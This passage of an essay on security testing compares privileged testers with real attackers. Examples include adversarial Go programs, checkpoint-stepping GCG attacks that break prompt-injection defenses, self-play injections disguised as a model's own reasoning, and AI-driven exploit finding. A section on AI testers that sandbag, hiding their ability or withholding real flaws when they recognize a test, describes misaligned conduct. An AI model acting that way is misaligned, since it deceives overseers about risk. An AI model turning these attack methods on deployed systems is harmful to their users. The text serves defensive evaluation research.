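In a white-box review, the testers get the design and the code, so they don't have to steal the documents, bribe an employee or reconstruct the design from the finished product. Some of that material is very hard for an outsider to get. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), draft guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes design information so closely guarded that evaluators usually have to read it on the developer's premises. The evaluators then separately score how hard it would be for an outsider to obtain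 that information.

Other tests begin from an assumed break-in. The testers might start with an ordinary employee's login or a laptop already connected to the internal network. A real intruder would first need a convincing fake email, a stolen password or a flaw in the outer defenses. Without this head start, the testers might spend their whole two weeks trying to get in, and the owner would learn nothing about what an intruder could do afterward.

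In tests of European banks, the testers first try to break in on their own and get help if they get stuck. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out how to run red-team tests on live systems, using intelligence about real attackers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires significant banks to undergo such tests at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, and the staff defending the bank do not know about it.

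If the testers can't advance on their own, the few insiders who manage the test may give them a "leg-up". This might be information about how a target system works or access to the internal network. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) allows a leg-up only where no reasonable alternative exists.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) explains that testers may need a leg-up because they ran short of time, did not understand the bank's business well enough, or were stopped by the bank's defenses. The leg-up therefore substitutes for extra months of work, an insider's knowledge or a better attack than the testers could devise. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) requires the final report to list every leg-up and every attack path that failed, so readers can separate what the testers achieved from what the bank gave them. For example,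 if the testers failed to get a login, were given one and then reached the payment system, the bank's outer defenses stopped these testers but its inner defenses did not.

Smartcard evaluators can get specially prepared versions of the product. An "open sample" lets them run their own test software on the chip and bypass some of its protections. In a "sample with known secrets", they know or choose the key the card is supposed to hide.

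ENISA gives the example of an attack that uses flashes of light to disturb a chip until it reveals a key. The evaluators must find the right spot, moment, energy and beam width, and the card may disable itself if it detects the attack. On an open sample they can look for weak spots without ruining cards, then attack the real product at the best one. If they know the key, they can check whether the part they have recovered is correct and estimate how long the rest would take. Such samples replace much trial and error, which matters because ENISA expects testing a new chip to take only about three person-months.

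An attack that works only with special samples may not threaten cards in ordinary use. Evaluators therefore rate the attacker's effort twice, once assuming the attacker has only ordinary cards, and once based on what the evaluators did, with points added for the difficulty of getting the samples. They usually use the lower rating. But they treat the attack as impractical if it would be impractical on ordinary cards, the special samples are not publicly available, and the developer formally states that users can't reach the special function on cards in the field. Evaluators must also consider "sibling products", similar cards on sale with fewer protections, because an attacker could practice on those.

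### A weak Go player that beats a superhuman one

All these practices assume that access can make up for skill. The board game Go allows an unusually clear test of this assumption, because anyone can measure how well a program plays. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the experiments began, plays far better than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary could not read KataGo's weights, but it could query KataGo's neural network for its response to any position. It also trained against earlier, weaker versions that KataGo's developers had released, moving to a stronger one whenever it won often enough.

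The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, after training with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, which can take over an hour on a high-end home computer, the adversary won 36 of 50 games. Yet human amateurs could beat the adversary. The adversary beat KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of the enthusiasts and professionals who had used KataGo for years had exploited this weakness.

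Access made a large difference to the adversary. It won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other superhuman programs, which it had never been able to query. But a Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games, learned the trick and won more than 90% of games against a KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. An owner therefore can't dismiss a weakness just because the testers needed special access to discover it, since others may be able to exploit it without that access once somebody understands it.

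Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to have the program practice from hand-made positions containing the ring trick. The second alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, the team built a new program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's kind had caused the blind spot.

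The adversary from 2022 no longer beat the version of KataGo that had practiced from hand-made positions. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained new adversaries against each defense, again with query access. The table shows how often these new adversaries won. A defended program is generally harder to beat when it examines more positions per move.

| Defense | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
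|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training, adversary A | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training, adversary A | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of training, adversary B | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary that won 91% of its games used a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, while the others in the table used variations on the ring. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, calls strong Go programs superhuman on average but not in the worst cases.

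The two adversaries that faced the nine-round defense show how much a privileged test can miss. Adversary A won only 4% of games when the program examined 4,096 positions per move, and further training had stopped helping. Adversary B won 42% of games against a program that searched 16 times as many positions. A tester who had only A's result might have wrongly concluded that deeper search nearly solved the problem. Both adversaries could query the final program, but B had also trained against every version from the nine rounds, using more than five times as much computing power as A.

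These experiments show that access can replace skill at Go. They did not test whether it can also replace skill at attacking, because the people who built the adversaries were specialists in this kind of attack.

### Stepping stones into a defended model

An experiment on language models separates the value of extra time from the value of inside knowledge. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) examines two defenses, StruQ and SecAlign. Both retrain a model, in many small steps, to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted text.

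The standard attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds 20 exclamation marks after the hidden instruction. It then uses the model's internals to replace them, step by step, with whatever makes the model more likely to obey. Against one model with SecAlign, GCG succeeded in only 6% of cases.

Developers can save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Yang and colleagues first ran GCG on an early checkpoint, which was still easy to attack. They used the resulting string as the starting point for the next, slightly more resistant checkpoint, and so on up to the finished model. The success rate rose to as much as 96% against SecAlign and 100% against StruQ, in sets of 50 test cases.

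When the team gave ordinary GCG the same total number of steps, its success rate improved only marginally. Extra time helped little because the search had no good starting point. The checkpoints supplied one and turned one very hard search into a series of easier ones, which a computer could carry out without any new idea. Some defenses, such as a random 128-bit key, offer no such intermediate targets.

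Real attackers would not normally have the checkpoints, so Yang and colleagues tried the attack without them. They made 51 artificial checkpoints by blending the weights of the original and defended models in different proportions, which anyone who can download both models could do. The attack succeeded in 18 of 20 cases with these checkpoints.

They also took an attack string developed on one defended model and tried it on a similar model that Meta had released separately. It worked in 64% of cases, although they could only send prompts to that model. Strings from less closely related models never worked. Some outsiders could therefore have found the weaknesses, but the results don't show that someone attacking a secret model with no closely related public model could have done so. Other attackers, including Nasr and colleagues, have since broken these defenses without the checkpoints.

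Yang and colleagues argue that strong confidence in a defense is justified if it survives an attacker with unrealistic advantages. Their experiment supports using such tests to find flaws early. But neither defense survived, so the experiment gives no evidence about how a defense that passed would do against later attackers.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI ran a privileged test with a more reassuring result on gpt-oss, a language model it released in 2025. OpenAI published the model's weights, so anyone could download it and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests or to become better at fulfilling them. Later fixes would not reach copies already downloaded.

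In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make OpenAI's open-weight model as dangerous as an attacker could, before its release. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They also used OpenAI's own best training methods, which an outsider would have to match.

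They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. Then they trained it on biology tasks with a web browser, and on 264 hacking puzzles with a command-line terminal. Its biology scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused. But it still scored below o3, another OpenAI model, on all but one of the main biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" level of dangerous capability. The hacking training made little difference. The model never completed an attack in simulated computer networks without hints.

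OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model had not reached "High" in either field. This is useful evidence about a criminal group that retrains the model with similar methods and less money. OpenAI's staff had a reason to want results that would allow the release, but an outside organization, SecureBio, helped with some of the biology tests and found the retrained model about as capable as o3.

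Wallace and colleagues list several ways a better attacker might get further. Their training data was fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were simple, and other researchers had achieved more by dividing the work among several AI agents. They also did not restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data.

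Repeated attempts could also help. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of professional-level hacking puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. Someone searching published source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not.

All these possibilities were known at the time of the test. Attackers who have downloaded the weights can also use methods invented years later. The result is therefore weaker evidence about what people will eventually do with the model than about what they could have done in 2025.

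### When failure tells the owner about a stronger outsider

Suppose the consultants testing the file server know every technique an outsider knows and have at least as much information, access and time. They could then carry out any attack that the outsider could. If they find nothing, the main remaining doubt is whether they missed something they could have found.

A head start can make up for a difference in speed. If the source code lets the consultants find a certain kind of flaw 20 times as fast, they will find it sooner than an outsider who is ten times as quick but doesn't have the code. The consultants lose this advantage if the outsider steals the code.

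People with complete information can still miss what they are looking for, as Honeywell did when it searched for the trap door in Multics. Searching a large system takes a lot of work, even with full access.

Techniques the tester doesn't know are a more serious problem. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 30% chance the server has the swap flaw, and gives a consultant the code to read. If nine in ten consultants would think to ask what a user could do between the server's two steps, a review that finds nothing lowers the probability to about 4%. If only half would think of it, the probability falls to about 18%. If none would, it stays at 30%, whatever else the owner gives them.

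The ECB's guidance for bank tests lets red teams add a "Scenario X", in which they can use techniques that nobody has yet seen but that they expect in the future. The testers still have to come up with those techniques.

Owners can partly get around this limit by giving testers the result of an attack instead of information that might help with one. If the consultants start with an employee's login, the test begins where a real intruder would be after obtaining it, whether through a fake email or a technique that no one has yet imagined.

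The owner could go further and give the consultants complete control of the file server. Suppose the payroll file on it is encrypted and the key is on another machine. If the consultants still can't read the payroll, that is evidence that an intruder who took over the server couldn't either, even if the intruder got in by a method the consultants don't know. But the test gives much less evidence about whether an intruder could use an unfamiliar method to get from the server to the key or to break the encryption.

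Testers must also start with at least as much access as a real attacker would gain. The makers of the Flame spyware used their forged Microsoft certificate to disguise it as a Windows update. An intruder who gets in that way may have full control of a computer from the start, even one that an ordinary employee could never log in to. A bank that had tested only what an attacker could do with one employee's login would have had little evidence of how well it could resist Flame.

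## Using AI testers of rising strength to predict a stronger attacker

An owner can also vary the testers' ability while keeping their access the same. Suppose five AI models, each more capable than the last, attack the file server with the same access and budget. If they find 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 flaws, the owner might guess that the next model, which is stronger than any of the testers, will find about 32.

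AI models suit this method better than people do, because each model can start fresh on an identical copy of the server. Jones and colleagues extended a trend to more attempts by the same kind of attacker, but extending it to more capable attackers requires further assumptions.

### What the forecast depends on

The owner needs a scale that measures the strength of each tester and of the future attacker. General ability may be a poor scale. The program that beat KataGo, for example, would have ranked near the bottom in Go skill.

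The results also have to follow a smooth trend. If the testers find 1, 2 and 4 flaws and the next model finds 500, no reasonable curve through the early results would have predicted it.

The forecast also fails if the stronger attacker has a kind of attack that none of the testers had. For example, if none of the five models tries the swap, their totals leave out every flaw it would expose, but a sixth model might try it.

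### Jailbreaks and the capability gap

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested how jailbreaking depends on the strength of both the attacker and the target in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They used 22 language models as attackers and 29 as targets, for more than 600 pairs. Models trained to be safe often refuse to attack other models, so the researchers first removed that training from the attackers. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, using four published methods that imitate human tactics such as role-play.

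The team measured ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its exam score. Against a single target, the success rate followed an S-curve. It stayed low while the attacker was much weaker than the target, climbed steeply as the attacker caught up, and leveled off near the top.

To fit the curve, Panfilov and colleagues converted each score x to ln(x / (1 − x)), the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer. This stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 60% to 61%. The capability gap is the attacker's converted score minus the target's. For a typical target, the success rate p is given by

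ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

The team used this formula to forecast how well human red teams will do against future models, assuming a human tester would score 89.8% on the exam. The table gives the forecast for five targets.

| Target's exam score | Capability gap | Predicted success of human testers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.77 | 91% |
| 80% | 0.79 | 64% |
| 89.8% | 0 | 31% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 11% |
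| 99% | −2.42 | 0.7% |

### Weak tester or sound defense?

If a developer tested each of these five models with the same human team, the success rate would fall from 91% to 0.7%. In the formula, this drop comes only from the change in the targets' general ability, though the developer might credit better defenses. By the same formula, an attacker who scored 99% would succeed 89% of the time against the model that scored 95%, compared with 11% for the human testers. A falling success rate can therefore mean that the testers have become too weak to measure the defense.

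Attacks sometimes fail because the defense is strong. Four early models from Meta's Llama family resisted attackers much stronger than themselves, and Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the models' safety training was the reason. Some of these models also refused harmless requests, and one had probably been trained on attacks like those in the experiment.

Testers of different strengths can help separate the two explanations. If success climbs as the testers get stronger, the low figures came from weak testers. If it stays low even for testers well above the target's level, the defense is probably the reason. But when every tester is weaker than the target, consistently low success fits either explanation. At gaps of −4 and −3, the formula gives success rates of about 0.05% and 0.25%. Two such testers, each trying 50 requests, would most likely both record zero successes, although an attacker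 with a gap of +1 would succeed 72% of the time.

The experiment also gives the weakest evidence about stronger attackers, where an owner most needs it. As a check, Panfilov and colleagues compared a curve fitted to one family of models with results on leading models from Google and OpenAI, and it matched closely. But those models all outscored every attacker, so the check confirmed only that weaker attackers mostly fail. It could not show how steeply success against those models would rise with stronger attackers.

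The exam is only a rough measure of attacking skill. Scores in subjects such as psychology predicted an attacker's success better than science and mathematics scores did, and a better attack method shifted the whole curve in the attackers' favor. The team also warns that a weak model with special training might attack far better than its exam score suggests.

### A model trained only to attack

OpenAI has since trained such a specialist. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-5.5, then the company's best model, to find prompt injections. They used self-play, in which an attacker and several defenders train against each other. The attacker is rewarded when an injection works, and a defender is rewarded when it resists and still finishes its task. As each side improves, the other has to find new strategies. The training used about as much computing power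 as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent commercial models.

The team then had GPT-Red and ordinary GPT-5.5 attack a coding assistant in ten scenarios that involved stealing data. The two made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Someone who saw only GPT-5.5's results might have concluded that few attacks were left. The two models began with the same general training, so their scores on an exam like MMLU-Pro probably wouldn't have reflected most of this difference.

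Computing power also helps during the attack itself. In another of the team's experiments, as in Jain and colleagues' battles, learning from earlier attempts worked better than making the same number of separate attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts. Testers using the same model can therefore differ in strength because of their budgets and the software around them.

Self-play also produced something close to a new kind of attack. Early in training, the attacker mostly told the target to ignore its instructions. Later, it began disguising its text as the target's own reasoning, which worked against a wide range of models. The older GPT-5.1 resisted a set of these disguised attacks only 5.2% of the time. Extrapolating from the results of the early attacks would not have revealed this weakness.

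OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6, which then resisted the disguised attacks 95.9% of the time. In a separate exercise based on a public competition, GPT-Red's success rate fell with each successive OpenAI model and was below 4% against GPT-5.6. Some of that fall probably reflects real improvement. But GPT-5.6 had been trained against GPT-Red, and it is also more capable than the model GPT-Red started from. By Panfilov's curve, that difference in capability alone would lower the success rate.

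Wallace and colleagues tried to limit the effect of practice by keeping some attacks and whole types of task out of GPT-5.6's training. The model resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these groups. Its best result was 89%, which is good but well below the 96% in the competition exercise. They also note that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red does not try. A stronger tester with different training would show how much of GPT-5.6's resistance carries over to attackers it was not trained against.

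### Old flaws in well-tested software

In April 2026, Anthropic reported how it had used Claude Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities in ordinary software (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). The researchers gave the model a program with its source code and asked it to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file. Anthropic reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, nearly all without human guidance.

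One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. OpenBSD's developers added the flawed code in 1998, so it was present but unreported for most of the period in which Ozment and Schechter counted the system's vulnerabilities. The search took about 1,000 runs, cost less than $20,000 in total, and produced several dozen other findings.

Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, software that many video services use to read and convert files. Researchers had tested FFmpeg heavily and written papers on how to fuzz programs like it. The flaw appears only when a video frame is divided into 65,536 parts, and real videos use only a few. Every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it, but a model that reads the code can notice that a counter may run past its limit. Carlini and colleagues doubt that an attacker could do much with the flaw.

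Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, so the team also measured how often models could turn vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview's predecessor, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times. The test left out Firefox's sandbox and other layers of protection, so the 181 exploits can't be counted as ways to break into a real user's computer.

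### Would the predecessor have predicted the successor?

These results allow a backtest, which applies a forecasting method to a past case whose outcome is known. A hypothetical Firefox engineer in March 2026 knows that Opus 4.6 built two exploits and wants to forecast the next model's total.

A single result can't show a trend, so the engineer would have had to look at earlier models, which were no better. Two successes are so few that luck matters a lot. Over many repeats of the test, Opus 4.6's average could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2 to 7. A cautious engineer might have doubled the upper figure and forecast 14, but the true result was about 13 times that forecast.

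A second set of tests shows where such a forecast fails. Carlini and colleagues ran three models once on each of roughly 7,000 starting points in open-source programs. They graded each run's worst crash from level 1 to level 5, where level 5 means the model took full control of what the program does next.

| Crash level | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
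| 1 and 2 | about 250–275 | about 250–275 | 595 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | a handful |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An engineer who extended the line from Sonnet 4.6 through Opus 4.6 would have forecast no level-5 crashes from Mythos Preview, which caused ten. The rule of three would have given a correct limit, but only for Opus 4.6. After zero level-5 crashes in 7,000 runs, the engineer could have been 95% confident that Opus 4.6 would average fewer than three in another 7,000.

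The number of milder crashes only slightly more than doubled, which suggests how steady improvement can produce a sudden jump. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and fails if any one of them fails. A model that gets each step right 58% of the time completes all ten in about 0.4% of attempts, or 2 in 500. At 90% per step, it completes them in 35% of attempts, or 174 in 500. The step count and per-step rates are invented, but the resulting success rates are close to the Firefox results. The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar pattern in its independent tests of Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on hacking puzzles but significant improvement on many-step simulated attacks.

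A forecaster should therefore measure how far each failed attempt got. Someone who knew that Opus 4.6 completed 58% of the steps, and that this share was rising, could have anticipated the jump. ExploitBench, a newer benchmark, does this by scoring a model on how many of 16 intermediate abilities it gains over the target program. This helps only if the successor follows the same steps, so it would not have revealed a shortcut that no earlier model had tried.

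Combining many tests also gives a smoother trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review of the public evidence, merged about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. A forecaster using that trend would have expected such a model in about November 2026 instead of April, but would have been much closer than one using the Firefox count.

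Even this result benefits from hindsight, because the index includes benchmarks released after Mythos Preview. The best models already scored close to the maximum on the older benchmarks, and some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview. For a time, Mythos Preview therefore looked about equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI now considers much weaker at building exploits.

Whether Mythos Preview broke the trend depends partly on what the trend measures. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that it did not, after accounting for the time that had passed and the model's larger size. But he considers the renewed ability to build larger models a break in itself. A forecaster would have needed to know how large a model Anthropic planned to build. Looking for plans to teach it hacking would not have helped. Carlini and colleagues say they did not train the model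 specifically for these skills, which came with general improvements in coding and reasoning.

### A thousand flaws in Linux

In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a system of AI agents that searched the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. The agents found vulnerabilities, confirmed them and wrote repairs. In one run they confirmed 948 flaws that would let someone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports that the run cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per flaw.

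OpenAI also ran an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same surrounding software. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the older model exploited 166 flaws and the newer GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948. If Linux's developers had tested only with the older model and fixed every flaw it exploited, at least 782 of the 948 would have remained for an attacker using GPT-6 Cyber.

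The gain appears smaller on ExploitGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, a version of the older model that OpenAI had specialized for security work. The gain appears smaller partly because the comparison is with a specialized model. ExploitGym also has a ceiling, whereas Linux had none within the models' reach. ExploitGym's designers told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of its flaws can be fully exploited, so models that approach that share have little room to show further improvement.

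The assumption that stronger testers bring no new kind of attack also looks weaker after this run. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview combined well-known techniques in new ways, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said that the model had found no entirely new class of vulnerability. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber's attacks included at least ten previously unknown techniques. A new technique may still be a variation on an old one, and these were a small part of the total, but a defender extending a trend from April could not have included them.

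### Where a stronger model found little

Some of the apparent gain from stronger models may come from greater spending. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organizations that Epoch AI tracked were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above in May. Anthropic had just offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview, so the partners were searching far more than before. Epoch AI concludes that the model was clearly better at building exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget is unclear.

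The security startup AISLE claims that small, freely available models can recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic publicized. Recognizing a flaw in a passage of code that someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it among millions of lines. Still, if the claim is right, weaker testers could have found some of those flaws by looking in the right place.

The clearest case is curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet. Its maintainers had already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found flaws better than the earlier tools.

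This is more reassuring about curl's security than a series of clean results would have been. The earlier scanners found real flaws, which the maintainers repaired, so these testers could find flaws in this code. When a stronger tester then finds almost nothing new, the most likely explanation is that few flaws of the kind these models look for remain. But language models may miss the same flaws as each other, so the result is weaker evidence about what would turn up with a fuzzer, which finds many flaws that models miss, or with a model that uses new techniques.

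Curl's result also doesn't carry over to other projects. OpenBSD, like curl, had a long record of careful review, but the same model found dozens of flaws there. Linux is far larger than curl, at around 40 million lines of code. An owner has to run the series of testers on the actual system and see whether the stronger ones stop finding new flaws.

### Testers that hold back

An AI tester may deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Panfilov and colleagues list it among the growing problems of relying on AI red teams. A model that recognizes a test could hide what it can do, and the most capable models may be the best at recognizing one. The strongest testers' scores would then be too low, and the forecast would underestimate a stronger attacker.

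An owner can plant known flaws in a copy of the system and check how many the tester reports. This would expose a tester that makes little effort or refuses the work, but it might not expose one that can tell planted flaws from real ones, since it could report the planted flaws and withhold the real ones.

Memorization can cause the opposite error. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit old Linux vulnerabilities, it sometimes cited published exploits. A benchmark of old flaws can therefore overstate a model's ability to exploit new ones, which is one reason the team turned to unreported flaws.

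### How long a test with the best model holds

Suppose the owner of the file server runs the strongest available model on it with the full source code, fixes what it finds, and repeats this until several runs find nothing. An attacker who uses the same model or a weaker one, with no more money or access, will probably find little, although different instructions or better surrounding software can help the same model find more. This applies to a large group of attackers, including people with no hacking skill. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers without security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

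The result loses value when attackers get a better model. Firefox's record suggests how soon that can happen. After Opus 4.6 produced 112 confirmed bug reports for Firefox, Mozilla worked with Mythos Preview, which it rated as highly as an elite human researcher. In November 2026, about seven months after Mythos Preview's release, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 vulnerabilities that Mozilla classed as high severity, according to Bot Mutiny.

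The seven-month lead in Epoch AI's index implies a similar period, although its confidence interval runs from July 2026 to May 2027. Attackers who have to wait for cheaper or freely available models would take longer.

The system changes too, and each update can add flaws that no earlier test could have found. TechSpot reports that researchers found about 500 vulnerabilities per Linux release for versions 6.9 to 6.19, about 1,000 from version 7.0, and more than 1,500 in version 7.2. AI tools found most of the recent ones. The figures do not separate new flaws from old ones that better tools uncovered, but either way a clean result for one release is weak evidence that the next is secure.

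Defenders can partly keep up if they get each new model before attackers do. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers. During early access, the defenders' testers are stronger than most of their attackers.

Developers have no such head start when the attacker is the new model itself. While that model is still in training, they can use only earlier models to test whether a sandbox will contain it. Once training ends, they can also ask the new model to attack the sandbox, but they would have to trust it to do its best. If they rely on earlier models instead, the tester may be much weaker than the attacker, as when Opus 4.6 produced 2 exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181.

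## Certificates that name the attacker they cover

An owner who can't test against every future attacker can at least state the strength of the attackers the tests covered. Certificates under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, do this. An independent laboratory attacks the product, and if the attacks fail, a public body certifies that the product resists attackers up to a stated strength. Many chips in bank cards and identity cards have these certificates.

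### Adding up what an attack needs

The standard calls an attacker's strength their attack potential. Evaluators measure it by scoring attacks, because weaker attackers can carry out easy attacks. The evaluators' manual, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), assigns points for five things an attack may need.

| Factor | Least demanding | In between | Most demanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find the flaw and carry out the attack | up to a day: 0 | up to a month: 4; up to three months: 10 | over six months: 19 |
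| Expertise | layman: 0 | proficient: 3; expert: 6 | experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | public: 0 | restricted: 3; sensitive: 7 | critical, known to a few people: 11 |
| Access to the product | unlimited, or none needed: 0 | under a day: 1; under a month: 4 | a month or more: 10 |
| Equipment | standard: 0 | specialized: 4; custom-made or tightly controlled: 7 | several kinds of custom-made equipment: 9 |

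The evaluators add up the points, and the total falls into one of five bands. Before the evaluation, the developer chooses a target level of vulnerability analysis, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. The product fails if any working attack scores too low for that level.

| Total | Attack potential needed | Levels the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | none |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
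| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 |

If an attack worth 21 points can break a smartcard, the card therefore fails AVA_VAN.5 but could still pass AVA_VAN.4. A card certified at AVA_VAN.5 can also have known weaknesses, as long as any attack that exploits them is worth at least 25 points.

Evaluators also search harder at the higher levels. For AVA_VAN.1, they search public sources for known weaknesses. For AVA_VAN.2, they also draw on their experience of similar products, and for AVA_VAN.3, they follow up concerns they find in the design documents. AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 require a planned search through all the evidence the developer supplied.

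The manual concedes that its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for some products. It also warns that the factors can substitute for one another, since better equipment or more skill can save time. This substitution matters a great deal when a new tool provides both equipment and skill.

### One flaw, three scores

The swap attack on the office file server shows how the scoring works. Evaluators who follow the manual's checklist of common weaknesses would think of the swap even if the two consultants did not, because the checklist includes the delay between checking a request and carrying it out.

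Suppose an expert needs three months to find the flaw and get the timing right, which scores 10 for time and 6 for expertise. The software is sold publicly and runs on ordinary computers, so knowledge and equipment add nothing. The attack takes several days of access to the server, which adds 4. The total is 20, so the server could still earn a certificate at AVA_VAN.4.

Suppose an AI tool lets a layman do the same work in a week. If the developer supplies it only to approved customers, it arguably counts as tightly controlled equipment, worth 7 points. It counts as standard equipment once anyone can use it.

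| Factor | Expert without AI | Layman with a restricted AI tool | Layman with a public AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 5 |
| Attack potential needed | High | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |
| Levels the server can still meet | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 | none |

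The server and its flaw are the same in all three columns, but the flaw that was compatible with the second-highest level now rules out even the lowest. The times are invented, but the change in expertise has a real precedent. Anthropic engineers without security training got a working exploit from Mythos Preview overnight.

The rules allow for attacks becoming easier. The manual mentions attack tools that other people create and give away, which let someone with little expertise do an expert's work. ENISA's smartcard guidance, which has its own point tables, stops counting the effort of inventing an attack once the certification authorities decide the technique is mature. It also sorts equipment partly by price, with anything up to €10,000 counting as standard and anything above €200,000 as bespoke. It notes that these tables will need revision as tools get cheaper, but revising a table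 doesn't rescore the certificates that evaluators issued under the old one.

O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, lists AI agents as a "new topic" in rating the time a software attack takes. O'Donoghue chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry body for secure devices. In the same slides, O'Donoghue complains that people use the smartcard method on products it was never meant for. Smartcards contain little software and mostly face attackers who physically hold them, while a connected device mainly has to resist attacks over a network.

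### Attacks that don't reach the score sheet

Evaluators don't have to look for attacks above the level they are certifying, but they report any they find as residual vulnerabilities. *Scheme Note 22* (2020), guidance from the Swedish certification body CSEC, limits this reporting. An evaluator working at AVA_VAN.2, which covers Basic attackers, has to report only weaknesses in the next band up, Enhanced-Basic. CSEC's reason is that evaluators typically won't recognize weaknesses that need a very high attack potential to exploit.

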